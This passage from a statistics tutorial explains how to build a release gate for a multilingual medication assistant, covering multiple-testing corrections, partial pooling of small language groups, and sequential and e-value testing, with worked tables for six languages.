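Holm's correction limits this chance to 5% and is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. The developer ranks the languages by p-value, here the probability of a result at least as good if the true failure rate were exactly 10%. With six languages, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/6, the next at most 0.05/5, and so on. The developer stops at the first language whose p-value exceeds its limit.

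| Language | Failures | p-value | Holm's limit | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60 of 1,200 | <0.0001 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Spanish | 18 of 300 | 0.0097 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Yoruba | 1 of 40 | 0.08 | 0.0125 | No |
| Bengali | 6 of 90 | 0.19 | – | No |
| Quechua | 0 of 12 | 0.28 | – | No |
| Polish | 27 of 150 | >0.99 | – | No |

Spanish passes narrowly. Under Bonferroni, its limit would be 0.0083 and it would not pass.

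Spanish also loses its pass if the developer wants a single 5% cap to cover both false passes and false fails. *Simultaneous testing of hypotheses and alternatives* (2025) proves that Holm's procedure then has no advantage over Bonferroni's. Holm's procedure relaxes the limit after each rejection because fewer true hypotheses remain to protect. But when the gate tests both "Spanish breaches" and "Spanish complies", and does the same for the other five subgroups, one hypothesis in each pair is always true, so there are always at least six to protect.

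Without a correction, speakers of each language have the same 5% limit on the risk of a wrong launch. The correction makes sense if one wrong launch would damage the whole product, but it makes passing harder for small groups. At a level of 0.0083, a language needs 46 perfect answers to pass instead of 29.

### When one fail blocks the release

False fails accumulate in the same way if a single fail blocks the release. With six languages at the threshold, the chance of at least one false fail is again up to 26%. This mainly affects borderline assistants, since one that truly fails 5% of questions almost never gets a fail verdict.

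Holm's correction can limit these errors too. The p-value for a fail is the probability of seeing at least that many failures if the true failure rate were 10%. For Polish it is 0.0019, which is below the threshold of 0.0083, so Polish still fails after the correction.

But in a gate that releases everything not shown to be harmful, this correction favors the developer over users, because each added group makes every fail harder to establish. Suppose the developer splits the language groups by sex and age band, making sixty groups, and one of them has four cases. Without the correction, three wrong answers would be enough for a fail (p = 0.004). Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.0008, so all four would have to be wrong.

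For long lists like this, the developer can control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false fails among all fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

*p*(*k*) ≤ *k* × 0.05 / *m*

It then marks the first *k* groups as failing. With sixty groups, the tenth-smallest p-value can be as high as 0.0083, compared with 0.00098 under Holm. If the procedure flags twenty groups, about one of them might be a false alarm. The guarantee holds for independent results and for common kinds of positive dependence.

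That is a sensible way to decide which of sixty groups to investigate first, but a poor basis for a release decision, where each error has its own consequences. Schultzberg makes this argument for product changes, citing an estimate that about 70% of tested effects are truly zero. In that setting, even ordinary tests at the 5% level produce false discovery rates of 18% to 25%.

### Does RISED need its correction?

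Bellibatlu and colleagues require a clinical model to meet all eight of RISED's release criteria, but also apply Holm's correction across the eight. A criterion fails only if its interval lies entirely beyond the limit and its p-value is below Holm's threshold. If the two conflict, the verdict is inconclusive.

The release decision does not need this correction. A model must pass every criterion, so the intersection-union argument already limits false releases, provided each criterion has a valid test. The correction can change a fail to inconclusive, but the model still isn't released. This change can save work, because a fail starts a search for the cause while an inconclusive result calls for more data. The correction did not change the two fails among the synthetic patients, which both had p-values below 0.001.

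The published p-values are also inconsistent. Every listed null hypothesis is that the model breaches a limit, so a small p-value should support a pass. Three criteria with small p-values pass, but two others with small p-values fail. A fourth criterion passes with a p-value of 0.43. Its measured 3.6% is far below the 15% limit, so with 2,000 patients a test in either direction should give a p-value near 0 or 1.

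Separate p-values for passing and failing would avoid the confusion. The significance level for a pass stays at 5%, and the team can apply Holm's correction to the p-values for failing if false fails are a serious problem.

### An order of precedence

Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Update Counts*, give an explicit order for combining verdicts. They test methods for updating what a language model knows. Each method must teach the model a new fact, make the fact last, and leave unrelated answers intact. In the terms used here, their order is:

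1. **Fail** if any required test fails.
2. Otherwise **missing** if any required result is absent or invalid.
3. Otherwise **insufficient evidence** if any result is undecided.
4. Otherwise **pass**.

A fail comes first because no other result, however strong, can make up for it. With one updating method, the model learned the new facts in all six settings but met neither of the other two requirements in any of them, so all six failed. Missing comes before insufficient evidence because nobody has yet run a valid test, for example when the Quechua grader never returned the answers.

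The medication assistant's combined verdict is "fail" because it failed in Polish. If the developer fixes its performance in Polish, the combined verdict becomes "insufficient evidence". The record should keep all six verdicts, because "fail" alone would hide the three languages that need more test questions, which the developer could commission while engineers work on Polish.

### Blocking and advisory tests

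Some measurements can be reported without being allowed to block a release. RISED reports whether a model's risk scores follow patients' medical need, but excludes the result from the release decision because it depends on how need is measured. Among the synthetic patients, the correlation between risk scores and need was 0.73 with one measure of need and 0.60 with another, on either side of the 0.70 limit.

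*AgentX* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement for experiments on recommender systems. A change that breaches a guardrail goes to human review, where reviewers can accept a moderate deterioration if the benefit is large enough. That may suit a trade-off between clicks and loading time. In the medication gate, it would let better English answers offset dangerous Yoruba ones, which a separate requirement for each language is meant to prevent.

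The developer could let a fail in any of the six languages block release and treat fails in the sixty crossed groups as advisory. An advisory fail should still require a named person to investigate and record a decision before release. The plan must assign these tiers before the test, and it should not make a language advisory just because its sample is small.

### Choosing groups after seeing the results

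If developers can redraw the groups after seeing the results, they can often make a failing release pass. Combining English, Spanish and Polish into "European languages" gives 105 failures in 1,650 cases, with an upper bound of 7.4%. Combining the rest into "other languages" gives 7 failures in 142 cases, with an upper bound of 9.1%. Both groups pass, so the release passes, even though the Polish answers are no better and no Quechua questions were added.

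Conversely, a critic can search the subgroups for a failure. If sixty groups are exactly at the threshold, and each is large enough for its test to have the full 5% false-fail rate, the chance of at least one false fail is 95%.

Zhao and colleagues fix their requirements before seeing any scores. If a rule says a requirement must be chosen in advance and somebody chose it afterwards, they count that requirement as failed, even when the measurement is valid. A release gate should be more flexible when new findings call for caution. If a reviewer notices bad answers to older Polish women, the developer should investigate and may hold the release. But the group should be tested on new questions before anyone treats its error rate as established, and a newly drawn group should never be used to turn a hold into a release.

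### Testing the gate before using it

These rules interact, so the developer should try the whole gate on simulated assistants before testing the real one. To do this, the developer chooses a true failure rate for each language, draws random results, applies every rule, and records the decision, repeating the process many thousands of times.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) uses this approach for product experiments with three metrics. It tests each candidate rule on 200,000 simulated experiments at each of three levels of correlation between the metrics. A single test of one main metric had a power of 0.785. Some shortcuts raised the power to as much as 0.897, but only by letting the error rate rise to several times the 5% limit. Bonferroni's correction stayed within the limit, with a power of 0.654.

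For the medication gate, the questions in each language are separate and each answer is right or wrong, so the binomial formula gives the long-run result of such a simulation. Simulation is needed when questions are clustered or a language model grades the answers. The table shows how often the gate would release four hypothetical assistants. "Original test" means the 1,792 cases as collected, and the next two columns divide the same total differently. The last column gives the results for a gate that blocks release only when a language fails.

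| True failure rates | All must pass, original test | All must pass, minimum of 179 per language | All must pass, equal split | Block only on a fail, original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in every language | 0% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| 5% in every language | 0% | 49% | 75% | >99% |
| 2%, but 10% in Yoruba | 0% | 4.1% | 4.9% | 96% |
| 2%, but 15% in Yoruba | 0% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 76% |

With the original test, the all-must-pass gate can never release anything, because twelve Quechua questions are too few to produce a pass. The gate that blocks only on a fail releases good assistants almost every time, but in three tests out of four it also releases an assistant that gives Yoruba speakers a bad answer 15% of the time.

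Guaranteeing 179 questions per language fixes both problems for an excellent assistant, but an assistant that just meets the 5% target has only a 50% chance of release. Otherwise, the verdict is almost always "insufficient evidence". Splitting the questions equally among languages raises that chance to 75% with the same number of graded answers, but makes the estimate of the overall failure rate less precise. The developer can choose between these two allocations before anyone writes a question.

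## Using data from other groups to judge a small one

Twelve Quechua questions are too few to produce a pass, but the developer also has 1,780 answers from the same assistant in five other languages. If the assistant does well in most of those languages, it may well do so in Quechua too. Partial pooling quantifies this inference by estimating a group's failure rate from its own data and that of other groups, using a model to set the weights.

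### A pooled estimate, step by step

The beta-binomial model treats each language's true failure rate as a draw from a shared distribution and uses that distribution as the prior for Quechua. (The Jeffreys interval also has a prior, but it uses no data from other groups.) The calculation has four steps.

1. **Find the average rate, *m*.** The five other languages have observed failure rates of 5.0%, 6.0%, 18.0%, 6.7% and 2.5%, which average 7.6%. Each language counts equally, because the prior describes languages and not questions.
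2. **Estimate how much the true rates differ.** The observed rates have a standard deviation of 6.0 points, but sampling noise accounts for some of that. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance leaves a true spread, τ, of about 5.4 points.
3. **Convert the spread into a number of imaginary questions, *s*.** The formula is *s* = *m*(1 − *m*)/τ² − 1, which gives about 23. A smaller spread would mean that languages resemble each other more, so the prior would count for more questions.
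4. **Combine the two sources.** For a language with *n* questions,

pooled rate = *w* × own rate + (1 − *w*) × *m*, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *s*)

| Language | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.0% | 98% | 5.0% |
| Spanish | 6.0% | 93% | 6.1% |
| Polish | 18.0% | 87% | 16.6% |
| Bengali | 6.7% | 80% | 6.9% |
| Yoruba | 2.5% | 64% | 4.4% |
| Quechua | 0.0% | 34% | 5.0% |

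English barely moves because 1,200 questions outweigh 23 imaginary ones. Two thirds of the Quechua estimate comes from the other languages.

The model also gives an upper bound. After *k* failures in *n* questions, the plausible true rates follow a Beta(*ms* + *k*, (1 − *m*)*s* + *n* − *k*) distribution. For Quechua that is Beta(1.75, 33.2), whose 95th percentile is 12.1%. Pooling nearly halves the 22.1% bound from the twelve answers alone, but Quechua still does not pass at the 10% threshold.

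Many published methods use a normal distribution instead, with the weight

*w* = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where SE is the group's standard error. This version needs care with perfect scores. Fogliato and colleagues suggest calculating the standard error from the group's own observed rate, which for Quechua would be zero. The weight on the group's own rate would then be 100%, and the "pooled" estimate would be a failure rate of exactly 0%. Estimating the variance from all groups together and dividing it by *n* avoids this.

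### Should Polish count?

Polish contributes most of the spread between languages. The other four rates average 5.0% and have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, less than the 2.2 points that sampling noise alone would produce, so the estimated spread without Polish is zero.

Taken literally, a spread of zero means every language has the same failure rate. Quechua's upper bound drops to 5.0%, so Quechua passes easily. But it would also have passed with all twelve answers wrong, or with no Quechua questions at all, because its own data have no weight.

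The estimated spread is zero only because there are just four languages, three of them with 300 questions or fewer. In the next table, the average stays at 5% but the assumed spread varies. A pass requires at least a 95% probability that the true rate is below 10%.

| Assumed spread between languages | Upper bound after 0 failures in 12 | Most failures that still pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 20% |
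|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.0% | 12 | 100% |
| 2 points | 7.9% | 2 | 56% |
| 3 points | 8.7% | 0 | 7% |
| 4 points | 9.2% | 0 | 7% |
| No pooling | 22.1% | None possible | 0% |

Quechua passes in every row that uses pooling, but does not pass when the prior includes Polish. Whether it passes therefore depends on whether Polish is relevant to Quechua, and twelve correct answers cannot show whether it is.

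The Polish results could reasonably be included or left out when judging Quechua, depending on why Polish failed. If engineers traced the failures to a faulty Polish drug glossary, they would have no bearing on Quechua. Without such an explanation, they are evidence that this assistant sometimes does badly in a language for reasons nobody foresaw. Dropping Polish only because its result was bad would be another way of choosing groups after seeing the results.

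### How much accuracy pooling adds

*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021), from Apple, is an early application to machine learning. It fits an evaluation model to the risk scores that a medical prediction model gives patients. The evaluation model describes how scores vary with age, sex, race and the true outcome, so patients who share some of a small group's attributes help to estimate how well the prediction model performs on that group. Miller and colleagues tested the method on simulated heart-risk scores, with samples of up to 10,000 people from a population of five million, and on hospital readmissions among people with diabetes. In all six simulated settings, at least one evaluation model gave more accurate estimates than each group's own data alone, and the improvement was largest for small groups.

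*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) models performance directly, with a regression that predicts each group's result from its race, age and sex, plus clinical features such as previous hospital visits. The regression also includes a separate term for every group, which lets it reproduce the group's own result, and a penalty that shrinks any term the data do not support.

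Researchers drew samples of 5,000 from 73,988 hospital admissions. Of the 32 groups, nearly half had fewer than 25 cases, and Hispanic women over 80 had six. Structured regression and two simpler forms of pooling all gave much more accurate estimates than each group's data alone, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. All three also outperformed Miller and colleagues' method. Their accuracy was similar, so a developer loses little by choosing a simple one.

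*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) adds data from other organisations that use the same model. Each needs to share only its group averages, group sizes and an estimate of the variance. The prior for a group's result combines an overall effect, an effect for each attribute such as sex or age, and an effect specific to the group. In a test on predicting incomes from census data in 50 US states and territories, pooling across them typically halved the average error, which would otherwise take about four times as many cases. The method improved on estimates from each state or territory's own data in all but two of the 50. For a medication assistant, hospitals that each have a few Quechua-speaking patients could combine their results. This is safer than using results from English speakers because the data concern the same language.

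Borrowing between different topics gained much less in Fogliato and colleagues' tests of four small language models. They first predict each topic's accuracy from features such as the model's confidence and the text of the questions, then weight that prediction against the observed accuracy. This approach is called empirical Bayes, because the prior comes from the data. The first two columns below give their results when every topic had the same number of questions. With own data alone, the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of questions, so the last column converts the gain into questions:

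| Questions per topic | Mean squared error relative to own data alone | Own questions that would be as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 24 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 58 |

At ten questions per topic, pooling data from other groups helps about as much as adding two questions to each topic. That may still be worthwhile for a developer with hundreds of topics, but a developer with one doubtful language might do better to write the two questions. Pooling can also make estimates worse. On one collection of text-generation tasks with large groups, it raised the mean squared error by 60%.

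### Pooling in government evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute has published software for this kind of analysis. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend hierarchical Bayesian models, in which results for a task inform estimates for its domain and vice versa. They present the approach as reliable even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. One example covers 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. Because the agents tended to succeed on every attempt at a task or fail on all of them, the example uses a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate.

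The priors in the worked examples would be risky defaults for a release gate. In the first two examples, the prior for the spread between domains puts about 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. With an average failure rate of 5%, a spread of 0.2 would place nearly all languages between 3.4% and 7.2%, and Polish, at 18%, would be more than seven standard deviations from the average. The prior does little harm in the examples because each benchmark has at least 257 answers, which is enough data to override it, but twelve Quechua answers would be too few.

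HiBayES also includes a rule for declaring two results equivalent when the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A gate should not use this rule for small groups, because their wide intervals make the test easier to pass. With a flat prior and no pooling, Quechua's 95% interval runs from 0% to 20.6% and English's from about 4% to 6%, so the two languages would count as equivalent based on just twelve Quechua questions. This is the same mistake as reading "no significant difference" as "equal".

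Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied a related method, mixed models, to 22 language models on three benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. A mixed model estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. The accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals. NIST, which published the work, says that this holds when the mixed model is well specified, and that mixed models need more assumptions but offer some ways to check them.

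*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods, from plain confidence intervals to hierarchical Bayesian models. On an agent benchmark, changing the amount of data moved the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort only a quarter as much as it moved estimates from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. This stability is useful, but it is weak evidence of accuracy in a small group, because an estimate that relies mostly on its prior will be stable even if the prior is wrong.

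### How pooling hides the group that matters

Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average by pulling unusual groups toward the rest. This is a serious objection to using it in a release gate, which exists to find unusual groups. In the table of assumed spreads, a language that fails one question in five, twice the permitted rate, passes 56% of the time when the developer assumes a spread of 2 points. With twelve questions, the rule that uses only the language's own data would never pass it.

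The published results show the same pull. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed errors by five commercial speech recognition systems, which made the most mistakes on recordings of Black men and the fewest on recordings of white women. Structured regression moved the estimates for both groups toward the mean, so the systems looked better for Black men than the raw data suggested. The pull was stronger when the researchers counted 105 speakers instead of 4,282 recordings, because the groups were then smaller.

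Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased toward less disparity, so they could make a system look fairer than it is. They advise readers to examine the intervals as well as the estimates.

Fogliato and colleagues' pooled intervals were about 20% narrower than intervals built from each group's data alone, and most contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time, against a target of 95%. But that target is an average across groups. Intervals that always contain the true rate in 95 languages and never in another five would meet it, and those five could be the languages in which the model gives dangerous answers. Fogliato and colleagues warn that anyone who uses these intervals to test a single group may draw unsupported conclusions. They add that someone who cares about only some of the groups should not minimise the average error.

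Pooling also complicates gap limits because, as Miller and colleagues point out, it makes the groups' estimates depend on each other, so the difference between them is harder to estimate. The formulas for comparing two separate groups assume independent results, so a developer should not use them on pooled rates.

### Can a better model protect unusual groups?

A statistical model can include predictors, so that its estimated failure rate varies with the kind of language. Chen and colleagues found that some language models do much worse in languages with little training data, so English is a poor guide to Quechua. A regression on the amount of training data would compare Quechua mainly with other languages that have little, such as Yoruba. This is probably the best reply in principle, and it suits an evaluation with dozens of languages. With only five, the developer cannot estimate the effect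 of training data precisely, and no predictor helps if a fault is peculiar to one language.

**Heavy-tailed priors.** The normal model pulls a group far from the average towards it by the same proportion as a closer group with the same standard error. A heavy-tailed prior allows for occasional extreme groups and pulls them less. This works when a group has enough data to show that it is extreme, as Polish does with 150 questions. With only twelve questions, a language that truly fails 18% of the time will typically fail about two, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck.

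**Checks of fit.** Miller and colleagues compare how well the evaluation model and a simple description of each group's own scores predict data that was not used to fit either. If the evaluation model does worse for a group, they revise it or go back to that group's own data. In their simulations, the check detected a model that left out the combined effect of race and age. That model's errors were much larger than those of estimates from each group's own data, even for some large groups. Their intervals still contained the true value slightly less often than they should, and much less often in Herlihy and colleagues' comparison.

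Checking a model's fit also requires data. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation between groups in the rate of missed readmissions, but concluded that their samples were too small to establish whether the groups differed. Similarly, a model may pass its checks in Quechua because twelve answers are too few to reveal a poor fit.

**Sceptical priors.** The most useful protection for a gate is to require that a subgroup still pass under a prior that gives substantial probability to the feared outcome. Suppose the assistant's failure rate in Quechua is either similar to its rates in the four better languages, which average 5% with a spread of 3 points, or 18%, as in Polish. One of the five other languages was bad, so let the probability of the second case be one in five. The assistant would get all twelve Quechua answers right with a probability of 9% if its failure rate were 18%,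 compared with 57% if Quechua were like the better languages. After the perfect score, the probability that the Quechua failure rate exceeds the 10% threshold is 6.3%, just too high for a pass.

The developer can also calculate how low the chance that Quechua does as badly as Polish must be, before seeing Quechua's results, for Quechua to pass. It must be below about one in seven. Results from five languages, one of them bad, cannot establish that the chance is that low.

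A stricter version sets the chance at one half. Twelve perfect answers then leave a 16% chance of a breach, and it takes 21 to bring that below 5%. The own-data rule needs 29, so using data from the other languages saves eight questions even with this sceptical prior.

With this saving, the developer's 5% cap on false passes no longer holds for every possible true failure rate. An assistant that truly fails 10% of the time would get all 21 answers right 11% of the time. The rule still guards well against the case it was set up to catch, since an assistant that fails 18% of the time would pass only 1.5% of the time, but it is weaker against a language whose failure rate is just over the threshold.

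### When a pooled estimate may count

A pooled estimate may support a pass when the group's own data fall just short of supporting one. For example, a language with 25 perfect answers has an upper bound of 11.3% from its own data, slightly above the threshold, but its chance of a breach under the half-and-half prior is only 2.8%. The developer should fix the prior and the comparison groups before the test, and whoever approves the gate should accept in advance that the 5% cap becomes an average over the values plausible under the prior. If the developer has promised users that cap in every language, pooling cannot guarantee it.

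Quechua has only twelve questions, so its pooled result can only help decide where to test next. Ranking a group wrongly for further testing wastes some graded answers, whereas passing it wrongly exposes patients to bad advice. Pooling is especially useful for ranking the sixty groups by language, sex and age, because the raw rates of tiny groups vary widely by chance and would fill both ends of the list.

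The ranking should use the chance of a breach rather than the pooled rate. Quechua and English both have a pooled rate of 5.0%, so they would rank equally by that measure. But with the prior that includes Polish, Quechua has about a 10% chance of breaching the threshold, while English has almost none.

A pooled estimate should never overturn a fail based on a group's own data. If those data show a breach, good results in other groups don't excuse it, and using them to pull the estimate back under the threshold hides a known problem.

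Anyone who reports a pooled verdict should disclose:

- the group's own failures, number of cases and upper bound, beside the pooled figures
- which groups supplied the prior, who chose them and when
- the prior's average and spread, and the weight on the group's own data
- the verdict without pooling, under the sceptical prior, and with the most influential group left out
- whether the stated coverage applies to each group or only on average.

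For Quechua, that record would show an upper bound of 22.1% from its own answers alone, 12.1% when data from all five other languages are added, and 5.0% when Polish is left out of those five. Readers could then see that the 5.0% bound gives almost no information about Quechua. Miller and colleagues write that "there is no substitute for better data", even though they have more reason than most to promote pooling.

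## Collecting more data without raising the error rate

The assistant failed one of 40 Yoruba questions and narrowly missed passing. A test of 46 questions allows one failure, so six more correct answers would be enough to pass. But an assistant with a true failure rate of 10% on Yoruba questions would get all six right 53% of the time (0.9^6).

Adding six questions would have been legitimate if the developer had planned it. Under the rule "test 40, and add six if exactly one answer fails", the total chance of a false pass is just under 5%. Without a plan, a developer who extends the test after one near miss will probably do so again. Passing with two failures requires 61 questions in total, and passing with three requires 76. If the developer is willing to extend the test to 76 questions, the chance of a false pass is 8.4%.

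### What repeated looks do to the 5% cap

Suppose the true failure rate in Yoruba is exactly 10%, and the developer checks the Clopper–Pearson bound after every 20 new questions, stopping as soon as Yoruba passes. The binomial formula gives the long-run result of simulating this:

| Cases so far | Failures allowed | False pass if this were the only look | False pass at this look or an earlier one |
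|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 60 | 1 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 80 | 3 | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 4 | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| 120 | 6 | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| 160 | 9 | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| 200 | 12 | 3.2% | 9.7% |

Each look on its own has at most a 5% chance of a false pass, but by 200 cases the chance of a false pass at any look so far is almost double that. The increase is slow here only because the exact bound's actual error rate is below 5% at these sample sizes, and it is faster with large samples. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives Armitage and colleagues' 1969 error rates for a 5% test as 14.2% after five looks and 37.4% after 100. With no limit on the number of looks, a false pass is eventually certain, which Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, call "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

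Discarding each failed batch and starting again is worse. A perfect score on a single batch of 29 questions is a valid pass, but a developer who tries ten fresh batches has a 38% chance of at least one false pass.

### Rerunning the same questions

A developer can also rerun the same 40 questions. This reduces prediction noise, the term in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) for variation in a model's answers to the same question. It does not reduce data noise, which comes from the choice of questions.

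Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems with each of two prompts. Even unlimited reruns could narrow the confidence intervals by only 14% for the median model and at most 23% overall. Treating every run as a separate case made the intervals for performance on new problems about half as wide as they should be.

Rerunning a test is useful when the question is about that fixed set of test items. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on a set of school mathematics problems. After two complete runs, its method had settled 41 of the 45 pairwise comparisons, with a guarantee that holds however often somebody checks the ranking. The paper states that this guarantee does not extend to unseen questions.

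Reruns also let a developer retest until a group passes. If the one Yoruba failure occurs in half of all runs and the other answers are always right, there is a 75% chance that at least one of two runs is perfect. The developer should fix the number of runs in advance and average their results.

### A planned second stage

The simplest valid way to continue is to plan two looks and divide the 5% between them. For Yoruba, the plan could be:

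1. Test 40 questions and pass if none fail. This uses 1.5% of the allowance.
2. Otherwise, continue to 179 questions and pass with at most 10 failures. This uses 2.6%.

The total chance of a false pass is at most 4.1%. A single test of 179 questions allows 11 failures, but adding the early look reduces that to 10. This lowers the chance of passing an assistant that fails at the 5% target rate from 81% to 73%. An assistant that fails 2% of the time has a 45% chance of finishing after 40 questions and needs 117 on average.

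Simply adding the two risks ignores their overlap, which Pocock's correction takes into account. For two equally spaced looks at a two-sided 5% test, it allows a significance level of 2.94% at each look, compared with 2.5% when the allowance is split equally. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's figure of 1.07% per look for ten looks. Alpha-spending functions let researchers change the timing of looks, provided the results do not prompt the change.

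*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to 206 models that process images and text. Stopping once the interval was within 2.5 points of the estimate cut the cost by 80%. But the tests began with 600 examples and relied on a normal approximation, so they are weak evidence of the savings for a language with 40 questions. Pocock's method also requires the developer to set the maximum number of looks in advance. Stopping before that maximum, for any reason, doesn't add false passes, but the developer cannot add looks beyond it.

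If the developer never planned a second stage, as with the real Yoruba test, one further test can still be run on new questions alone. The first test could pass only with no failures, so it used 1.5 percentage points of the 5% error allowance. The second test can use the remaining 3.5 points, which means it would take 32 answers with no failures to pass (0.9^32 = 3.4%). That leaves no allowance for a third test.

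### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets evaluators check the evidence after every answer. Wald developed it during the Second World War, and the US authorities kept it secret because it saved so much inspection work.

The developer chooses a bad failure rate and a good one, here 10% and 2%. The test tracks a likelihood ratio, the probability of the answers so far at the good rate divided by their probability at the bad one. The ratio starts at 1. A correct answer multiplies it by 0.98/0.90, or 1.089, and a failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. For a 5% false-pass risk and 80% power, Wald's limits are:

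- Pass when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16.
- Give up when it falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21.
- Otherwise, ask another question.

Reaching 16 takes 33 straight correct answers. Each failure multiplies the value by 0.2 and takes about 19 more correct answers to offset, since 1.089^19 is about 5. A group therefore passes at 52 correct answers if it has one failure, and at 71 if it has two. The test ends without a pass if the first answer fails, or if a second failure comes before the twentieth correct answer. Stopping in this way does not show that the failure rate exceeds 10%, so the verdict is still insufficient evidence.

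The sequential test needs about 44 questions on average for an assistant that truly fails 2% of the time, and it passes that assistant 89% of the time. The fixed plan with similar power takes 61 questions. The sequential test stops an assistant that fails 10% of the time after about 23 questions on average. Ramdas and Wang found a similar saving when testing whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time. The best fixed test needed 280 tosses, while the sequential test averaged about 139.

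Wald's limits are approximate, however. Counting every possible path for this test gives a false-pass risk of 5.3%, which is above the 5% cap. Ramdas and Wang use a stricter limit of 1/0.05, or 20, which guarantees that the risk stays at or below 5% but raises the requirement from 33 straight successes to 36.

Because the test uses 2%, an assistant that only just meets the developer's 5% target would pass only about 43% of the time. Testing 10% against 5% instead would suit such an assistant better, but passing would then take 52 successes if there are no failures, and about 13 more for each failure.

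### Testing by betting

Wald's test still requires a stopping plan. Anytime-valid testing removes this requirement, so the developer can check the results after every answer, pause for a month, and continue when there is more funding.

The evidence takes the form of an e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains it through gambling. A bettor has an initial stake of one unit and wagers, at fair odds, that the null hypothesis is false. The e-value is the amount the bettor then holds. Wald's likelihood ratio is one such bet. If the assistant truly fails 10% of questions, the average multiplier per question is

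0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1

so the bettor gains nothing on average, and loses if the failure rate is higher. A bettor in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one unit into 20. An e-value of 20 therefore allows rejection at the 5% level whenever the developer stops.

The undecided languages would have these e-values if the developer had chosen the bet before testing:

| Language | Failures | Betting on 2%: e-value | More straight successes to reach 20 | Betting on 5%: e-value | More straight successes to reach 20 |
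|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 6 of 90 | 0.08 | 65 | 1.5 | 49 |
| Yoruba | 1 of 40 | 5.5 | 16 | 4.1 | 30 |
| Quechua | 0 of 12 | 2.8 | 24 | 1.9 | 44 |

Choosing the better column after seeing the results would break the guarantee on the error rate. A developer who is unsure which bet to choose beforehand can stake half the money on each, which gives the average of the two e-values.

With a flexible sample size, a group with no failures needs 36 questions instead of 29, and a group with one failure needs 56 instead of 46. The extra questions seem justified when nobody knows how many Yoruba questions will eventually be available.

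Zhou, Ye and colleagues point out in *CELEUS* that an ordinary confidence interval can lose its stated coverage if an evaluator keeps updating it and stops once it is narrow enough.

Some Bayesians see no need to adjust for why the evaluator stopped collecting data, because a posterior distribution depends only on the prior and the data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) relies on this principle. It is a reasonable basis for describing performance, but it does not guarantee that threshold-level assistants pass at most 5% of the time, because their pass rate depends on how often the developer checks the results.

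### An evaluation that reached no verdict

*Deadline-Valid Replay* (Rui Gao, ICML 2026) compares ways of running a language model under a time limit: answering at once, generating several answers, exploring alternatives when the model's confidence is low, or abstaining. Gao replayed recorded answers on four benchmarks and counted a success when the correct answer arrived before the deadline.

No comparison reached the required e-value of 20, even though different methods led on different tasks and a leaderboard would have shown winners. The largest e-value was 3.675, and it was based on only three discordant prompts out of 120 (prompts where just one of the two methods succeeded). Correcting for all the comparisons would have raised the requirement to 1,440.

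Three discordant prompts were too few to settle which method is better. If the two methods are equally good, each discordant prompt is equally likely to favour either one, so a bet on it can at most double the e-value. Three prompts therefore give an e-value of at most 8, and reaching 20 takes at least five, all favouring the same method. Gao rightly reports the leads as descriptive and certifies none of them.

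### Spending a limited grading budget

According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, the main advantage of sequential testing is that it directs effort to where it can still change the result. English and Spanish have passed, and Polish needs repairs, so the next answers graded should be in the other three languages.

It usually makes sense to collect more cases for groups near the threshold than for groups far from it, but a group exactly at the threshold could use up the whole budget without a verdict. Yoruba and Quechua could each pass with a few dozen good answers. With the 5% bet, Bengali would need about 160 more questions on average even if its true failure rate is 5%, and about 600 if the rate is 6.7%. The developer might collect data for Yoruba and Quechua first and cap the number of questions for Bengali.

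A second bet, that the failure rate is 20%, lets testing stop early when a subgroup is clearly failing. Each failure doubles this bet's e-value, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.89. At a true failure rate of 40%, the e-value reaches 20 after about 15 questions. At Polish's observed 18%, it would take a little over 100 questions, saving about 40 of the 150 graded answers.

Evaluators may use the results so far to choose which language to test next, as long as they still draw the questions within each language at random. A reviewer who instead keeps picking hard Yoruba questions learns which kinds of questions the assistant fails on, but can't tell from them how often Yoruba speakers get a bad answer.

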